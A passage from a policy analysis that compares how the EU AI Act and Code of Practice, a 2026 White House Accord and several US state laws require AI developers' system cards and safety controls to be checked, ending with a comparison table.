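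For models with systemic risk, the code also calls for a Safety and Security Model Report, which combines parts of a system card and a risk report. The developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and describes its tests and safeguards. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks for them. These are useful because they let regulators see some of the graded answers. Five examples would rarely reveal a grading error that affected 2% of answers, but they might expose a test that was far too easy. The public gets a summary of the report only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

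The code normally requires independent external evaluators to test such a model as well. A developer can do without them if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable search. It must then explain their absence in the report. If evaluators take part, the developer includes any available reports from them. The code does not require evaluators to check the developer's account of its own tests, and an opinion on a system card would not satisfy the requirement to test the model.

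The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through its interface or source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request.

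With these powers, the Commission could examine a card as thoroughly as Fellside's auditor did, but it doesn't have to do so for every model or publish an opinion on the result. Illinois requires a check every year, but the penalty is small. A large developer caught misleading the Commission could pay far more, though the Commission may never carry out a check.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

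In an AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders, the companies committed to controls over their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside check, and an independent board committee that receives the results. Under the third commitment, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text.

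The word "or" gives companies a lot of freedom. One could hire an accounting firm to examine a year of classifier logs, another could ask a research group to attack its safeguards for a week, and both would have kept the commitment. "As intended" presumably means as the company intended, so a weak safeguard that works as planned could pass. The quoted commitments do not mention system cards or specify how often the assessment should take place, and they direct the findings to the board, not to the public.

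Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, but they don't appear to have published any yet. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors, and METR's work inside Anthropic, are the clearest examples so far of the kind of outside review the companies promised. An opinion on a system card could fulfil part of the commitment only if it covered how well the safeguards worked over a period, as well as whether the card was accurate.

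The Accord might become more important if Congress or a federal agency turned it into binding rules, a possibility its text mentions. Illinois allows a developer to follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules, but only if the federal version requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's and sets rules for reporting safety incidents. The Accord in its present form seems much too vague to qualify, and it has no rules for reporting incidents.

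### How the requirements compare

The last column below shows whether an opinion on a system card would satisfy any part of what each instrument requires.

| Instrument | Document covered | Who checks | Against what | Is the result public? | Would an opinion on a card satisfy a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework and transparency report, which can be a system card | The attorney general, if there is a case | Required contents and the ban on false statements | Only through enforcement | No, but it could be evidence of good faith |
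| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | State authorities | Similar to California | Mainly through enforcement | No |
| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Framework, transparency report, and statements about catastrophic risk | An independent auditor, every year | Section 10 of the Act | Yes, as a summary and a redacted report | In part, as evidence for the annual audit |
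| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None directly | The state approves or registers auditors | Rules on competence and independence | Registry and auditor criteria only | No, because no audit is required |
| FTC and securities law | Any claim that misleads consumers or investors | Regulators and courts | Whether the claim is false or misleading in a way that matters | Usually only if there is a case | No, but it could support the basis for a claim |
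| EU AI Act | Technical documentation | The European Commission, at its discretion | The Act's documentation and safety duties | Not routinely | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Model Documentation Form and Model Report | The AI Office; outside evaluators test the model | The code's commitments | Sometimes, as a summary | No |
| White House Accord | None | An external auditor or evaluator | Whether controls work as intended | No public report promised | In part, if the opinion covers how safeguards worked |
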